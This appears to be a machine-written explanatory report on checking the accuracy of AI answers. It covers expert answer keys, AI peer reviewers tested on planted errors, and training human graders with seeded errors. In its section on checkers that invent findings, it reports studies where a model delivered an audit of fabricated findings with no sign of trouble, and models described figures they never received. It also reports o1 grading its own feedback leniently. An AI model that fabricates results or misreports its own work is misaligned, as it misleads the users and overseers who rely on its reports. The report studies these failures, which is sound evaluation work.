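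Open-ended questions, which typically asked for a list, accounted for 40 of the roughly 50 highly problematic answers. With a closed question, the grader could often check the chatbot's answer against a single answer that matched the scientific consensus. A list gives a chatbot more chances to include something dubious and leaves more to the grader's judgement.

The 49.6% figure is based on potential harm, and the researchers wrote the questions to push the chatbots towards misinformation, so it does not mean that half of what chatbots say about health is false. The researchers acknowledge that their questions may have overstated how common bad answers are. Uçar and colleagues report that Draelos and colleagues, using questions in which patients sought medical advice, found problematic answers in 21.6% of cases for Claude and 43.2% for Llama. Draelos and colleagues rated between 5% and 13%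 of the four tested chatbots' answers as unsafe.

Newer models have also replaced all the models in the *BMJ Open* study. In November 2026, *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information* assessed 44 answers about a wrist injury. Eight contained an inaccurate or misleading statement, four from Copilot and four from Gemini 3.5 Flash. ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity had no such statements in 11 answers each, and none of the 44 answers gave potentially harmful advice. That is encouraging, but a chatbot that gets one answer in five wrong would have about a 9% chance of giving 11 answers without an error. The questions also covered a single injury and were not designed to mislead, so the results can't show how much chatbots have improved since February 2025.

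### An answer key that experts had approved

The answer keys that experts write and review for testing AI models can also be wrong. In January 2025, the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI published Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many academic fields. Specialists wrote the questions and answers, and other specialists reviewed them. Developers have used the exam widely to compare their best models.

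In 2025, FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, used human review and an AI analysis to audit the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. It found that about 29% had answers that were incorrect or misleading when compared with the published literature, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*.

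The instructions to the exam's original reviewers help explain how such answers passed review. According to *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a review took three to five minutes, and reviewers did not have to verify the reasoning behind an answer if that would take more than five. The hardest questions, whose answers most needed checking, were the most likely to be exempt. Experts did review the exam, but for many questions their review was closer to an impression rating than to verification.

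The way the organisers selected questions probably raised the share with wrong answer keys. They accepted only questions that leading models had failed, and a model also "fails" when it gives the right answer to a question whose key is wrong. Suppose that 5 of every 100 submitted questions have a wrong key and that a model correctly answers 90% of the other 95. It would fail about 10 of those 95 and all five with a wrong key, so about a third of the accepted questions would have a wrong key.

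Phan and colleagues responded to the audit with further expert reviews. They estimated that experts disagreed with the key on 15.4% of questions overall and on about 18% in biology, chemistry and health. The second figure rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to count a question as disputed. The rule for combining the experts' opinions therefore changes the estimate by about seven percentage points. It may also explain much of the gap between 18% and FutureHouse's 29%, so the two sides may disagree more about how much doubt makes an answer wrong than about the questions themselves.

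In February 2026, Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, published *HLE-Verified*, a more thorough check of the whole exam. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and the reasoning separately. Several models also attempted each question eight times, and internal experts made the final decision. The researchers kept 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 after two independent groups of experts had proposed repairs, and classed the remaining 689 as uncertain.

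More than 27% of the original answers may have been right, because a revision could concern an ambiguous question, a faulty step in the reasoning or a formatting error. Zhai and colleagues also placed questions in the uncertain group when a field had no firm way to settle them.

Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on average on the revised exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose original wording or answer was faulty. The simplest explanation is that many correct answers were marked wrong under the old key. But the experts revised the exam partly on the evidence of the models' answers. If they sometimes deferred to an answer that several models shared, scores would rise even where the new key is no better. Dratsch and colleagues' study of radiologists is a reason to take that possibility seriously.

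### What an expert grade has to record

Zhai and colleagues recorded more than a pass or fail for each question. For each part of a question, they noted the verdict, the type of error (from 19 categories), and how the experts had reached their decision. For the uncertain questions, they also noted the source of the doubt and the kind of specialist who might resolve it.

A grader can keep a similar record for an AI answer by treating each claim as a separate part. The pharmacologist's check of the lithium answer might look like this:

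| Claim | What she consulted | Verdict | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen can raise lithium levels | Reference work on drug interactions | Supported | – |
| It does so by reducing clearance by the kidneys | The same reference work | Supported | – |
| Halvorsen and Pritchard (2014) found a 34% rise in 212 outpatients | The journal's 2014 issues, and a medical database searched by author | Not found, probably fabricated | A study outside the database |
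| Check the level five days after the first dose | The same reference work | Supported | – |
| No important warning is missing | Nothing | Not checked | Advice for patients with kidney disease |

The second column is essential because it lets someone else repeat the check. For a claim that rests on a paper, it should name the passage the reviewer read. Reviewers also need "not checked" as a possible verdict. Without it, a reviewer who runs out of time must pass or fail a claim she hasn't checked, and the CPR instructors' grades suggest that many would pass it.

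The record should also state how long the expert spent on the answer and whether she formed her own view before reading it or anyone else's grade. If several experts grade the same answer, the record should include each one's first verdict as well as whatever they settle on after discussion. Otherwise a reader can't tell whether five experts checked the answer independently or one checked it and the other four went along with her.

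Such a record doesn't guarantee that the verdicts are right, since the pharmacologist may misread her reference work or the work may be out of date. But another pharmacologist could find that mistake by opening the same page. If the second column is blank, nobody else has a source to check, so the grade can't count as verification.

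## Can another model find what a reviewer misses?

Another model can find many errors that a reviewer misses, especially wrong calculations, contradictions between distant parts of a text and mistakes about well-known facts. In 2026, researchers planted errors in scientific papers, and the best systems found 70% to 80% of them. The same systems were worse at detecting when a real source doesn't support a claim, and worst at detecting omissions. Some checkers also report errors that don't exist.

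### How a model checks an answer

A model-based checker produces much the same record as the pharmacologist's table for the lithium answer. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Google DeepMind built to check single sentences from its chatbot Gemini. It splits the sentence into factual claims and searches the web for evidence on each. It then copies out useful quotations, reasons about whether they support the claim, and rates the claim and the sentence. The system does this 50 times and reports the most common rating. Its confidence is the share of runs that gave that rating.

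Any of these steps can fail, and the selection of claims often does. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 15 astrophysics and 15 machine-learning preprints and tested 12 AI reviewers on them. Their own system, Skepthical, has separate modules for citations, mathematics and numbers. When the citation module or the number module missed an error, it was usually because the module had never selected the sentence for checking.

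A checking model may also fail to look up cited papers when it can. The coding agent Claude Code had access to arXiv but never fetched a cited paper. It found 27% of the planted citation errors in astrophysics, while Skepthical, which had to read the cited papers, found 47%. In machine learning, Claude Code found 60% and Skepthical 53%, apparently because the models could recall enough of that literature to catch more errors without looking papers up.

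A model can have the right evidence and still draw the wrong conclusion. On unaltered papers, 30% of the main systems' objections to the mathematics were false in astrophysics, and 67% were false in machine learning. Finally, a checker can find an error and fail to report it. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes a reviewing system, built on a small model, whose reviews identified 27% of 115 planted reasoning errors. The system had noted some of the others in its working log but left them out of the review, so someone who reads only the review can't distinguish them from errors it never noticed.

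### A hundred errors in ten psychology papers

In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers by altering some statements and deleting others. Eleven AI systems reviewed the papers between March and June 2026. The table shows the best system from each company.

| System | Planted errors caught (of 100) | Comments made | Cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
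| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 | $0.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60 | 356 | $0.18 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 | about $50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 | $0.03 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 | subscription |

All 11 systems together caught 93 of the 100 errors. Pooling clearly helps, but the systems also tend to miss the same errors. If the five in the table missed errors independently, all five would miss only about 2% of them, but all 11 systems missed 7%.

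All seven were omissions. From one paper, Litvak had deleted the details of preregistration (a public record of the research plan) and the statement that the authors had reported all measures, manipulations and exclusions. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the authors reported only the results that worked. A careful reviewer would ask about them, but no system pointed out that they were missing. A checker that goes through a text claim by claim has no claim to check when the problem is a missing sentence.

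Litvak did not measure false positives. GPT-5.5 made about 51 comments per paper, and about seven of them identified planted errors. The other 44 might be about real faults in the original papers, matters of taste or false alarms. Systems that made more comments tended to catch more errors, so the ranking partly reflects how much each system commented. The 71% also depends on how hard the errors were to find, and Litvak discarded a first set as too easy. He only spot-checked the final set, and a language model matched the comments to the errors.

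### Objections that turn out to be right

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *To Err Is Human*, measured how often a checker's objections were correct. They had GPT-5 look for objective mistakes in published AI papers, such as faulty formulas or tables that contradict the text. A second GPT-5 reviewer then tried to remove false positives. The researchers examined 316 of the remaining objections and confirmed 263 (83.2%).

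To measure how many mistakes the checker missed, they planted 90 in copies of five of their own papers. The checker found 60% of them. It did best on mathematics (67%) and worst on wrong cross-references (54%). The low score on cross-references is odd, because checking that a reference points to the right table takes more patience than skill.

The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper across 2,500 papers. If 83% of those were real and the checker found 60% of all real mistakes, the papers had about 6.5 real mistakes each on average, of which the checker found 3.9. Most were minor. This rough estimate assumes that natural mistakes are as easy to find as planted ones. The researchers who confirmed the flags had also built the checker.

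Zubeldia and colleagues measured both kinds of error on the same systems. Their false-positive rate is the share of a system's flags on unaltered papers that were false, so it differs from the false-alarm rate used earlier.

| System and instructions | Errors found, astrophysics | False flags, astrophysics | Errors found, machine learning | False flags, machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 71% | 2.8% | 77% | 4.0% |
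| GPT-5.5, detailed | 61% | 3.4% | 81% | 13.0% |
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 61% | 8.7% | 64% | 9.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, detailed | 37% | 5.6% | 51% | 22.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 12% | 7.0% | 11% | 3.5% |

An editor who asks a model for a referee report without detailed instructions may get a very poor check or a fairly good one, depending on the model. Detailed instructions made Gemini much better at finding errors but also raised its share of false flags in machine learning. The reported rates of false flags may be too low because language models judged most of the flags and ambiguous ones did not count as false.

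Systems found fabricated content no more easily than trivial faults. The stronger systems found 54% of the mildest general errors, slips such as typos, in astrophysics and 71% in machine learning. They found only 41% and 45%, respectively, of errors one grade more serious, which included references to nonexistent evidence and results that contradicted the methods.

Real errors may be harder for models to find than planted ones. *When Auditors Fabricate* (Parekh, Ravinder and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 test by Son and colleagues on 83 published papers with errors serious enough to have led to corrections or retractions. No model found more than 21.1% of those errors. Much stronger models have appeared since, but scores on planted errors still need to be compared with scores on real ones.

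### When the checker invents its findings

Parekh and colleagues planted a typo, a reversed claim and an absurd phrase in each of 150 academic papers. One paper on supply chains now mentioned a "dolphin choir". They gave Gemini 3.0 Pro links to 60 of the papers and asked it to find what they had planted.

| Job | Papers | Planted items found |
|---|---|---|
| Single papers | 2 | 3 of 6 (50%) |
| Small job, batches of 3 and 7 | 10 | 18 of 30 (60%) |
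| Large job, six batches of 8 | 48 | 4 of 144 (2.8%) |

In the large job, the model returned a full list of findings without reporting any difficulty. The list included a "telepathic squirrel" and a "quantum-powered toaster", neither of which appeared in any paper. The model had apparently picked up the pattern in what the researchers had planted and generated more examples like it.

A reader could not have told that this report was worthless, because every invented finding came in the requested table with a page number, the supposed original wording and a reason, exactly like the real findings from the smaller jobs. Inventions in an ordinary audit would probably be harder to spot than one about a telepathic squirrel. For example, a checker might falsely report that a percentage on page 7 disagrees with a table, and an editor who trusted the report could send the authors looking for a mistake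 they never made.

Parekh and colleagues attribute the collapse to the size of the job, but their design doesn't establish this. In the small job, the model found 15 of the 21 items planted in a batch of seven papers, and one more paper per batch is unlikely to explain a fall to almost nothing. They acknowledge that in the large job the model may have failed to open the links and written its report without the papers. Pasting the papers' text into the prompt would test this. Either way, the model gave no sign that anything had gone wrong, so the danger to the user is the same.

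Other models have described material they never received. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) had two older open-weight models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, review 165 conference submissions. In some runs the models received only the text and were told to write "not assessable" about figures. Half of these reviews described the figures anyway.

A simple text search can catch many invented findings. Software searches the document for the words the checker quotes and discards the finding if they aren't there. The search can't determine whether a genuine quotation contains an error, and it doesn't help when the checker reports that something is missing.

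### Scores that do not depend on the content

The same two models gave nearly equal scores to submissions that reviewers had clearly rejected and those they had clearly accepted. Given only the text, the models averaged between 7.0 and 7.2 out of 10 for every group of papers, while human reviewers' averages ranged from 3.4 for clear rejections to 6.8 for clear acceptances. The models also found only 12.1% of 145 planted errors, or 22.2% when told to cross-check numbers and figures.

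Scores that track human opinion may still be a poor measure of the content. Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores*, had three models score 58 articles that a university department had already rated internally. The models' scores correlated moderately with the department's, and about as well when the models had only the title and abstract as when they had the full text. Langfeldt and colleagues call the score a guess, and a model that does equally well without the methods, data and results can't be evaluating them.

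A quality score based only on an abstract can be a useful guess, for example when deciding which of 200 articles to read first, because abstracts contain some information about quality. But an invented result on page 12 would not change the score. One review based on an abstract asked for more detail about the sample and the data coding, which the full article provided. Gemini 2.0 Flash's scores barely varied even when it received the articles as PDFs. It gave a 3 out of 4 in 95% of 1,740 runs.

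Models can also favour their own work. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great*, Chen, Haldar and colleagues (2026) compared feedback from OpenAI's o1 and nine teaching assistants on 90 programming students' answers. Three researchers scored the feedback without knowing who had written it, and o1 scored it with the same rubric. The researchers gave o1's feedback an average of 8.5 out of 10 and the assistants' feedback 7.9. But o1 scored its own feedback higher than the researchers did and the assistants' feedback lower, which exaggerated its modest lead.

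A judge from another company may not solve this. Chen and colleagues cite evidence that models favour text they find predictable, which would include text from similar models. Their experiment used only one judge, o1 from late 2024, so it can't show whether o1 favoured its own work or just that style of writing. It also measured teaching quality, not factual accuracy. Still, anyone who has a model check its own answers should expect the check to be lenient, as it was when agents judged whether they had completed a task.

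### Testing a checker on damaged answers

Before relying on a checker, users can give it answers with known amounts of damage and see whether its scores fall as the damage increases. In *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026), Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues started with 100 questions and their correct answers. A model paraphrased each answer, ranked its facts by importance, divided them into four groups and falsified one group after another. This produced five versions of each answer, from undamaged to severely damaged.

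One question was which country the United States won its independence from. The first damaged version changed the date of the Declaration of Independence from 4 July to 5 August 1776, and the second changed the year to 1781. Later versions described the national holiday as "an unofficial event", and the last replaced British rule with Spanish rule.

The researchers compared two methods that both had the correct answer for reference. An LLM judge scored the answer as a whole. A claim-splitting method broke the answer and the reference into single claims and counted how many matched. In the table, −1 would mean a perfect correlation between greater damage and lower scores.

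| Method | Linear correlation (Pearson) | Rank correlation (Kendall) |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge, six open models | −0.62 to −0.74 | −0.70 to −0.86 |
| Claim splitting with GPT-4o mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
| Claim splitting with an open model and a small comparison model | −0.82 and −0.83 | −0.94 and −0.96 |

Ignoring ties, a rank correlation of −0.95 means that the more damaged of two answers gets the lower score about 97% of the time, compared with 85% at −0.70. Splitting answers into claims worked well even with cheap models, and larger models were not always better judges.

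The test suits claim splitting, because the damage consists of false facts and the method counts facts. It is less useful for judging harm. The independence answer named the right country until the last step, so a student given the third version would still have answered the question correctly, whereas changing one dose could make a medical answer dangerous. The judges were also small or fairly old models, and stronger ones might do better.

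In *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models* (2025), Aali, Bikia and colleagues at Stanford University had models produce 840 medical texts, such as summaries of radiology reports, with instructions to introduce errors of varying severity. Twelve physicians graded the results by risk to patients on four levels, from no risk to high risk. Fabricated claims were the most common error, at 46% of the total.

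GPT-4o then judged which texts were unsafe. It missed 16.5% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 13.9% of the safe ones, for a d′ of 2.06. On the 90 texts that several physicians had graded, it did about as well as a single physician. The team also trained models on artificially damaged texts, which made small models considerably better but mainly raised GPT-4o's threshold for flagging a text. Its false-alarm rate fell to 9.4% while its miss rate rose to 20.8%, and d′ barely changed (2.13).

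These results are much better than those of the trainee doctors who judged exam answers (d′ of 0.44), but the tasks differ. For most of the Stanford texts, the model had the original report or conversation and only had to compare the text with it, whereas the trainees were not given a source. In addition, more than half of the Stanford texts were unsafe. If only 5% were, about three in four of GPT-4o's warnings would be false.

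### Where a model helps and where both fail

A model adds most to a human grader when the two make different mistakes. Jain and colleagues compared their checker with non-specialists recruited online on 1,918 sentences. The checker was right 87.7% of the time and individual people 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was lowest, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the majority verdict of several people was right 71.3%. Using people's verdicts for those sentences and the checker's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

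Accuracy rose to 91.3% when people also saw the checker's search results and quotations, but not its verdict. Seeing the verdict and its reasoning helped them when the verdict was right but misled them when it was wrong. After more practice, people did just as well without the quotations, and seeing the checker's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate.

Models are useful for catching errors that a person could recognise but is likely to overlook. All 12 teachers accepted the mistake about DNA in the meiosis video, but an LLM judge flagged it. Bianchi and colleagues' checker caught a paper overstating the size of a dataset a hundredfold. It had no search tool, so the correct size must have come from its training. People remain better at some judgements of value. In Langfeldt and colleagues' study, a human reviewer noted that one article's results would interest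 few people outside the place where the authors did the research, while the models praised its international quality.

A reviewer and a second model are both likely to miss an error when the evidence is in a source that neither opens. Adding another checker helps only partly. In astrophysics, Skepthical and Claude Code found almost unrelated sets of citation errors, but together they would have found only about 60% of the errors. The remedy is to require the checker to retrieve the source for every citation that matters and show the passage it found.

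Both also tend to miss omissions, and more careful reading may not help much. A checklist written beforehand can help because it lists specific statements to look for. The question "Does the paper state that it reports all measures?" would have exposed one of the seven errors that every system missed, and "Does the answer warn patients with kidney disease?" would expose the omission in the lithium answer. Someone who knows the field has to write those questions.

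## How can graders in a specialised field be trained and calibrated?

An organiser can train graders on practice answers with known errors, then measure how many errors each grader catches and how often she flags a correct claim. In the best-supported training method, graders score examples and compare their scores with an agreed standard. Nearly all the evidence for this method comes from staff appraisal and medical exams, and even there the results are mixed. Training can't replace looking claims up, so the grading form has to require graders to do it.

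### Scoring accuracy on its own

If a form has a single question about reliability, a grader can let clarity or length make up for a factual error. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and comparison of large language model responses to patient questions*, made this harder by using separate questions. Five gynaecologists graded 90 answers from ChatGPT-5.5 Instant and DeepSeek-V3 to questions about a positive test for high-risk human papillomavirus (HPV), which can cause cervical cancer. They scored accuracy, safety, agreement with guidelines, completeness and understandability from 1 to 5. They also marked, yes or no, whether each answer contained a major error and whether it could cause harm. An answer counted as containing a major error, or as potentially harmful, if at least three of the five gynaecologists said so.

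Average scores alone would have hidden some of the potentially harmful answers. DeepSeek's three answers about a positive HPV test with a normal cell test averaged 4.07 across the five scales, but the experts judged all three potentially harmful. Its answers about whether HPV always leads to cancer averaged lower, at 3.95, and the experts judged none of them harmful. The form also needed separate yes-or-no questions about harm and major errors, because the experts judged ten of the 90 answers potentially harmful but found a major error in only one of those ten. An answer without a major error can still do harm if it reassures a patient who needs an examination.

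A form for AI answers should have another field for fabricated content, because experts may not agree that it is a major error. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted single errors in medical answers and asked 12 clinical reviewers, including doctors and medical students, whether each error would change a diagnosis or treatment. Two reviewers judged each of 117 errors and agreed on 69% of them. Invented evidence was one of the error types they disagreed about most, since it can make a reader more confident without changing the treatment. The invented lithium study might not count as a major error by that test.

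A better form doesn't ensure that graders read it as intended. Oliveira and colleagues replaced their five-point scales with a yes-or-no question and a space for comments, but evaluators continued to misread answers and to differ over what counted as a fault. All three evaluators gave the same verdict on LeChat's answer about restrictions on AI in schools, so counting only the verdicts would have shown perfect agreement. But one thought the answer was out of date, another thought it was incomplete and the third thought it was off topic.

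The longer forms were also demanding to fill in, and Oliveira and colleagues cut the number of questions per round from ten to seven and then to six. A short form with a few well-defined fields is therefore a sensible start, but graders still need to practise with it.

### Criteria, claims and sources

The next step is to divide the answer into parts that a grader can judge separately. For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), 182 professionals in law and finance wrote 10 to 30 criteria for each of 1,100 tasks. Each criterion had to cover one point, allow a yes-or-no verdict, and contain all the information needed to reach it. The professionals also weighted each criterion from −10 for a severe error to +10 for an essential point.

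Independent experts accepted 93.9% of these criteria as valid, but when two experts used the criteria to grade answers, their agreement (kappa) was only 0.589. Experts evidently find it easier to agree that a criterion is fair than to agree on whether an answer meets it.

Criteria written in advance also miss errors that nobody expected. Suppose a rubric for the lithium answer allots 8 points to the kidney mechanism, 8 to the monitoring advice and 5 to a warning about kidney disease. The answer omits the warning, so it earns 16 of the 21 points (76%) with or without the invented study.

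Farrow and colleagues found this problem in three medical benchmarks. They had a language model grade pairs of answers that differed by one planted error, using each benchmark's own rubrics. The most common result was a tie. On HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark with criteria written by physicians, the AUROC for telling the original answer from the damaged one was only 0.599. On its 2026 successor, HealthBench Professional, it was close to chance. The newer benchmark averages about two criteria per question, compared with 11 for HealthBench, so there are fewer that could cover the damaged fact.

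The grader therefore also needs to list the answer's claims and record a source for each verdict, as the pharmacologist did for the lithium answer. If she has not opened a source for a claim, the form should allow only the verdict "not checked". That gives her a reason to look up even the references that seem sound.

A test with a model gives some idea of what claim-by-claim checking can add. Farrow and colleagues took 380 answers that contained a planted error but had tied with their originals, and had a model look up each claim on the web. The model selected the planted error for checking in 88.7% of the answers and flagged it in 87.5% of those, so it caught about 78% of the errors overall. It also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody had verified the originals, so some of those flags may have been right.

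Human graders might do better because they can recognise a poor source, or worse because they tire more easily. If they don't have time to check every claim, they should start with those that someone would act on and those with a figure or a reference. In the lithium answer, these are the 34% rise and the five-day check.

### Hiding the author

Graders who know which system wrote an answer may let its reputation influence their scores. Hao and colleagues replaced the models' names with codes, but they acknowledge that experts could have recognised a model by its wording or layout, and they did not test for this. In a study by Shemtob and colleagues, doctors could usually tell GPT-4's summaries from a person's. An organiser can check whether her graders can identify the source by asking them to guess it after they submit their final scores. If they can't tell two systems apart, about half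 their guesses should be right.

Earlier grades should also be hidden from graders, because a wrong suggestion can mislead even experienced specialists. In the tests for *GANDR* (2026), a system that writes and checks legal answers, graders saw neither the name of the system nor the score from an LLM judge. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), three people rated recorded conversations with AI without knowing which recordings the researchers had altered. Each rated the recordings in a different random order, so that they would not all reach the same ones when tired.

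An organiser can standardise the layout by putting every answer in the same font, removing bold text and decorative headings, and moving references to the end. The wording of the answer and the details of each reference must not change, since a mismatched year may be the only visible sign of a fault. A table of doses should also stay a table, because readers need its layout. The evidence that layout alone raises ratings is limited, so this is mainly a low-effort precaution.

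Standardising the length of answers would change their content. HealthBench Professional instead adjusts its scores for length (*InclusionMed*, 2026). This makes comparisons between systems fairer but doesn't help graders find errors in long answers.

### Examples for each point on the scale

Two graders can read the same definition and still set the boundary between scores differently. In the tests for *GANDR*, two people and an LLM judge scored 120 legal answers from 1 to 5. The two people agreed almost perfectly, with a weighted kappa of 0.979 (this measure counts large disagreements more heavily). But whenever the LLM judge gave an answer a 4, both people gave it a 5. Treating 4 and 5 as one score raised exact agreement with the judge to 86% and changed no pass or fail decision. If nobody can explain the difference between two points on a scale, the organiser should merge them or find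 examples that show the difference.

Such examples are called anchors. Hao and colleagues defined every point in words, and the middle column below gives their definitions for accuracy. The right-hand column adds invented anchors based on the lithium answer.

| Score | Definition | Possible anchor |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Completely correct | Every claim confirmed, including a real study that found the stated rise |
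| 4 | Generally correct with only minor omissions | The same answer without the name of the journal |
| 3 | Partly correct but with important limitations | Sound advice, but an invented study supplies the only figure |
| 2 | Mostly incorrect | Correctly says that lithium levels rise, but gives the wrong mechanism and advises against monitoring |
| 1 | Completely incorrect or seriously misleading | Says that ibuprofen lowers lithium levels and advises a higher lithium dose |

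Without the anchor for 3, a grader could reasonably give a 4 to the answer with the invented study, because its advice is "generally correct". A set of anchors should also include a well-written but wrong answer and a badly written but correct one, to show graders that presentation doesn't count towards accuracy.

Written descriptions of each rating level are probably not enough to train graders. *Does Benchmarking of Rating Scales Improve Ratings of Search Performance*, about handlers who rated search dogs, concludes that a list of benchmarks was insufficient for at least some of the raters and suggests that they might also need to see and discuss examples. Rating search dogs is very different from checking references, but both require graders to learn where one level ends and the next begins.

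### Practice against an agreed standard

Frame-of-reference training has graders practise using the scale's anchors, to replace each grader's private standard with a shared one. The trainer explains each part of the scale and shows examples of good and poor work. Graders then score new examples on their own, see the agreed scores, and discuss why theirs differed.

The main support for frame-of-reference training comes from research on staff appraisal. *Rater training revisited* (Roch, Woehr and colleagues, 2012) updated a 1994 meta-analysis with more than four times as many studies and concluded that this training improves rating accuracy. The size of the improvement depended on how accuracy was measured, and it was among the largest for differential accuracy, which is roughly how well a rater ranks people on each separate quality. For AI answers, the equivalent would be ranking them correctly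 on factual accuracy even when they differ in style.

Results from medical education are less encouraging. Thampy, Callanan and colleagues (2026), in *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations*, reviewed 20 studies of examiners who watch students perform clinical tasks. Most of the studies used frame-of-reference methods. Some reported better accuracy or agreement, while others found little change or harsher marking.

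The largest trial in the review, by Yeates and colleagues, involved 171 assessors at 12 medical schools. The trained group spent 35 minutes watching an excellent and a borderline performance, reading explanations of the agreed scores, and discussing them. Overall, they scored no more accurately than the control group, but they were more accurate on borderline performances, and scores varied less among the examiners with the most unusual scores. An organiser with little time should have graders practise on borderline answers, since most graders already agree about very good and very bad ones.

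In another trial in the review, 21 doctors scored videos of medical students, and those who had attended a 90-minute workshop marked more severely but no more accurately. Such training changes graders' threshold for flagging an error (*c*) but not their ability to tell errors from correct work (d′). Harsher marking can look like progress, so a programme has to count its graders' false alarms as well as the errors they catch.

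The appraisal studies may look better for several reasons. *Rater training*, a study of which parts of the method work, notes that earlier experiments lacked rigorous control groups. It found that repeated practice ratings improved accuracy on their own, so some of the improvement attributed to discussion may have come from practice. Thampy and colleagues also cite evidence that experienced examiners respond less to training when the agreed standard conflicts with their own. Specialists who grade AI answers will often be in that position.

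Longer training does not clearly make graders more accurate. *Rater Training in Medical Education* describes a trial in which 44 surgeons had either a short or a long version of the training. Accuracy was 80% after the short version and 88% after the long one, but the difference could be due to chance. In *Understanding contexts and mechanisms through which video based benchmarking promotes alignment*, Edwards, Yeates and colleagues (2025) interviewed examiners about the benchmarking exercise. According to Thampy and colleagues, the interviews suggested that long sessions may overload examiners, and that examiners paid less attention when they already knew the agreed score. Graders should therefore commit to a score before they see the agreed one.

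Researchers have begun to use similar exercises for AI answers. For *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour* (2026), seven people coded a set of AI responses on 20 attributes, attended a workshop to resolve their disagreements, and then coded again. The researchers compared both rounds with three experts' judgments. Because all seven people attended the workshop, any improvement could have come from coding a second time rather than from the workshop.

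The agreed standard for factual accuracy has to come from verification. The CPR instructors in Park and colleagues' study had practised together without the sensors, and they still missed most of the faults. Before using the lithium answer as an example, the trainer needs to check the literature to confirm that the study it cites does not exist.

### Forty practice answers, ten with known errors

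An organiser can test each grader with seeded errors, which are known errors placed in otherwise sound answers. Farrow and colleagues' method for making them would also suit training. They planted one error per answer. A program then checked that nothing else had changed, a model checked that the error was present and could matter, and clinicians reviewed a sample.

Suppose a pharmacist grades 40 practice answers, ten of which contain one seeded error each. Experts have verified the other 30. She flags four of the ten faulty answers and three of the sound ones. Her hit rate is 40%, her miss rate is 60% and her false-alarm rate is 3 / 30, or 10%:

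d′ = z(0.40) − z(0.10) = −0.25 + 1.28 = 1.03

c = −½ × (−0.25 − 1.28) = +0.77

Four of the grader's seven flags were right, so she can tell faulty answers from sound ones to some extent, but she is reluctant to object. The teaching experts who checked a model's scores for Dong and colleagues showed much the same pattern.

Ten errors are too few for a precise result. Exact 95% confidence intervals, the kind Hao and colleagues used for their small counts, are 26% to 88% for her miss rate and 2% to 27% for her false-alarm rate. Her d′ could be anywhere from about 0 to 2, so she might be little better than a guesser or a good grader who did worse than usual.

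The individual errors are more useful for feedback than the rates:

| Seeded error | Planted | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Invented reference | 4 | 1 |
| Real source that does not support the claim | 3 | 0 |
| Wrong dose | 2 | 2 |
| Missing warning | 1 | 1 |

The trainee caught the errors that a pharmacist can recognise but missed nearly all those that require checking a source. The trainer can see from her record of sources whether she never looked or looked and drew the wrong conclusion. If she never searched for the three invented references she missed, she needs to change her routine. If she opened the three papers that don't support the claims citing them but read only the abstracts, she needs practice in finding the relevant passage.

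The trainer should review the false alarms just as carefully. Perhaps two were real references she had looked for in only one database, and the third was an unusual but correct dose. The trainer would show her where to find all three.

Telling her to be stricter would only move her threshold. At a neutral threshold, she would catch about seven of the ten errors but also flag about nine of the 30 sound answers. If she gets that result in a retest on 40 new answers, her judgement has not improved, but if she catches seven errors with only three false alarms, her d′ has risen to 1.81.

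The organiser should set the pass mark before the retest, for example at least seven of ten seeded errors caught and no more than three false alarms. A grader who catches 40% of errors on average would reach seven by luck about 5% of the time, while one who catches 80% would fall short about 12% of the time. Graders chosen for retraining because of a low first score tend to score a little higher on the retest even if the retraining had no effect, since some of them were unlucky the first time. Estimating one grader's miss rate to within about 15 percentage points would take around 40 seeded errors, which could be spread over several months of ordinary work.

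A grader who keeps failing should do other work. *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark of professional tasks, had senior specialists review each expert's trial work and excluded experts whose work was inconsistent in quality.

Seeding answers with known errors and giving graders feedback on them is a reasonable idea, but there is little direct evidence for it. Dong et al. and Zhou et al. used known errors to measure reviewers, not to train them. *Leveraging feedback mechanisms to improve the quality of objective structured clinical examinations* notes that even for examiners in medicine, there is little evidence on individual feedback based on their scoring.

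Training may lead graders to focus too much on the kind of error they have been shown. Something similar happened when Farrow and colleagues added criteria that named each type of error. The model caught 90.6% of the fabricated evidence, but it also frequently flagged real evidence as fabricated, especially studies published after its training data ended. A person who has just missed three invented references might likewise start to distrust every unfamiliar one and stop checking doses.

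Varying the seeded errors reduces this risk. Farrow and colleagues list 13 types of medical error, including missed contraindications, wrong thresholds and conclusions stretched to the wrong patients. The organiser can leave one or two types out of the feedback but include them in the retest. If graders improve only on the types they have practised, they have learned to recognise those errors rather than to check more thoroughly. Becker and colleagues found that known errors help mainly when they resemble the real ones, which is another reason to copy errors that actually occur.

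### Two graders and an adjudicator

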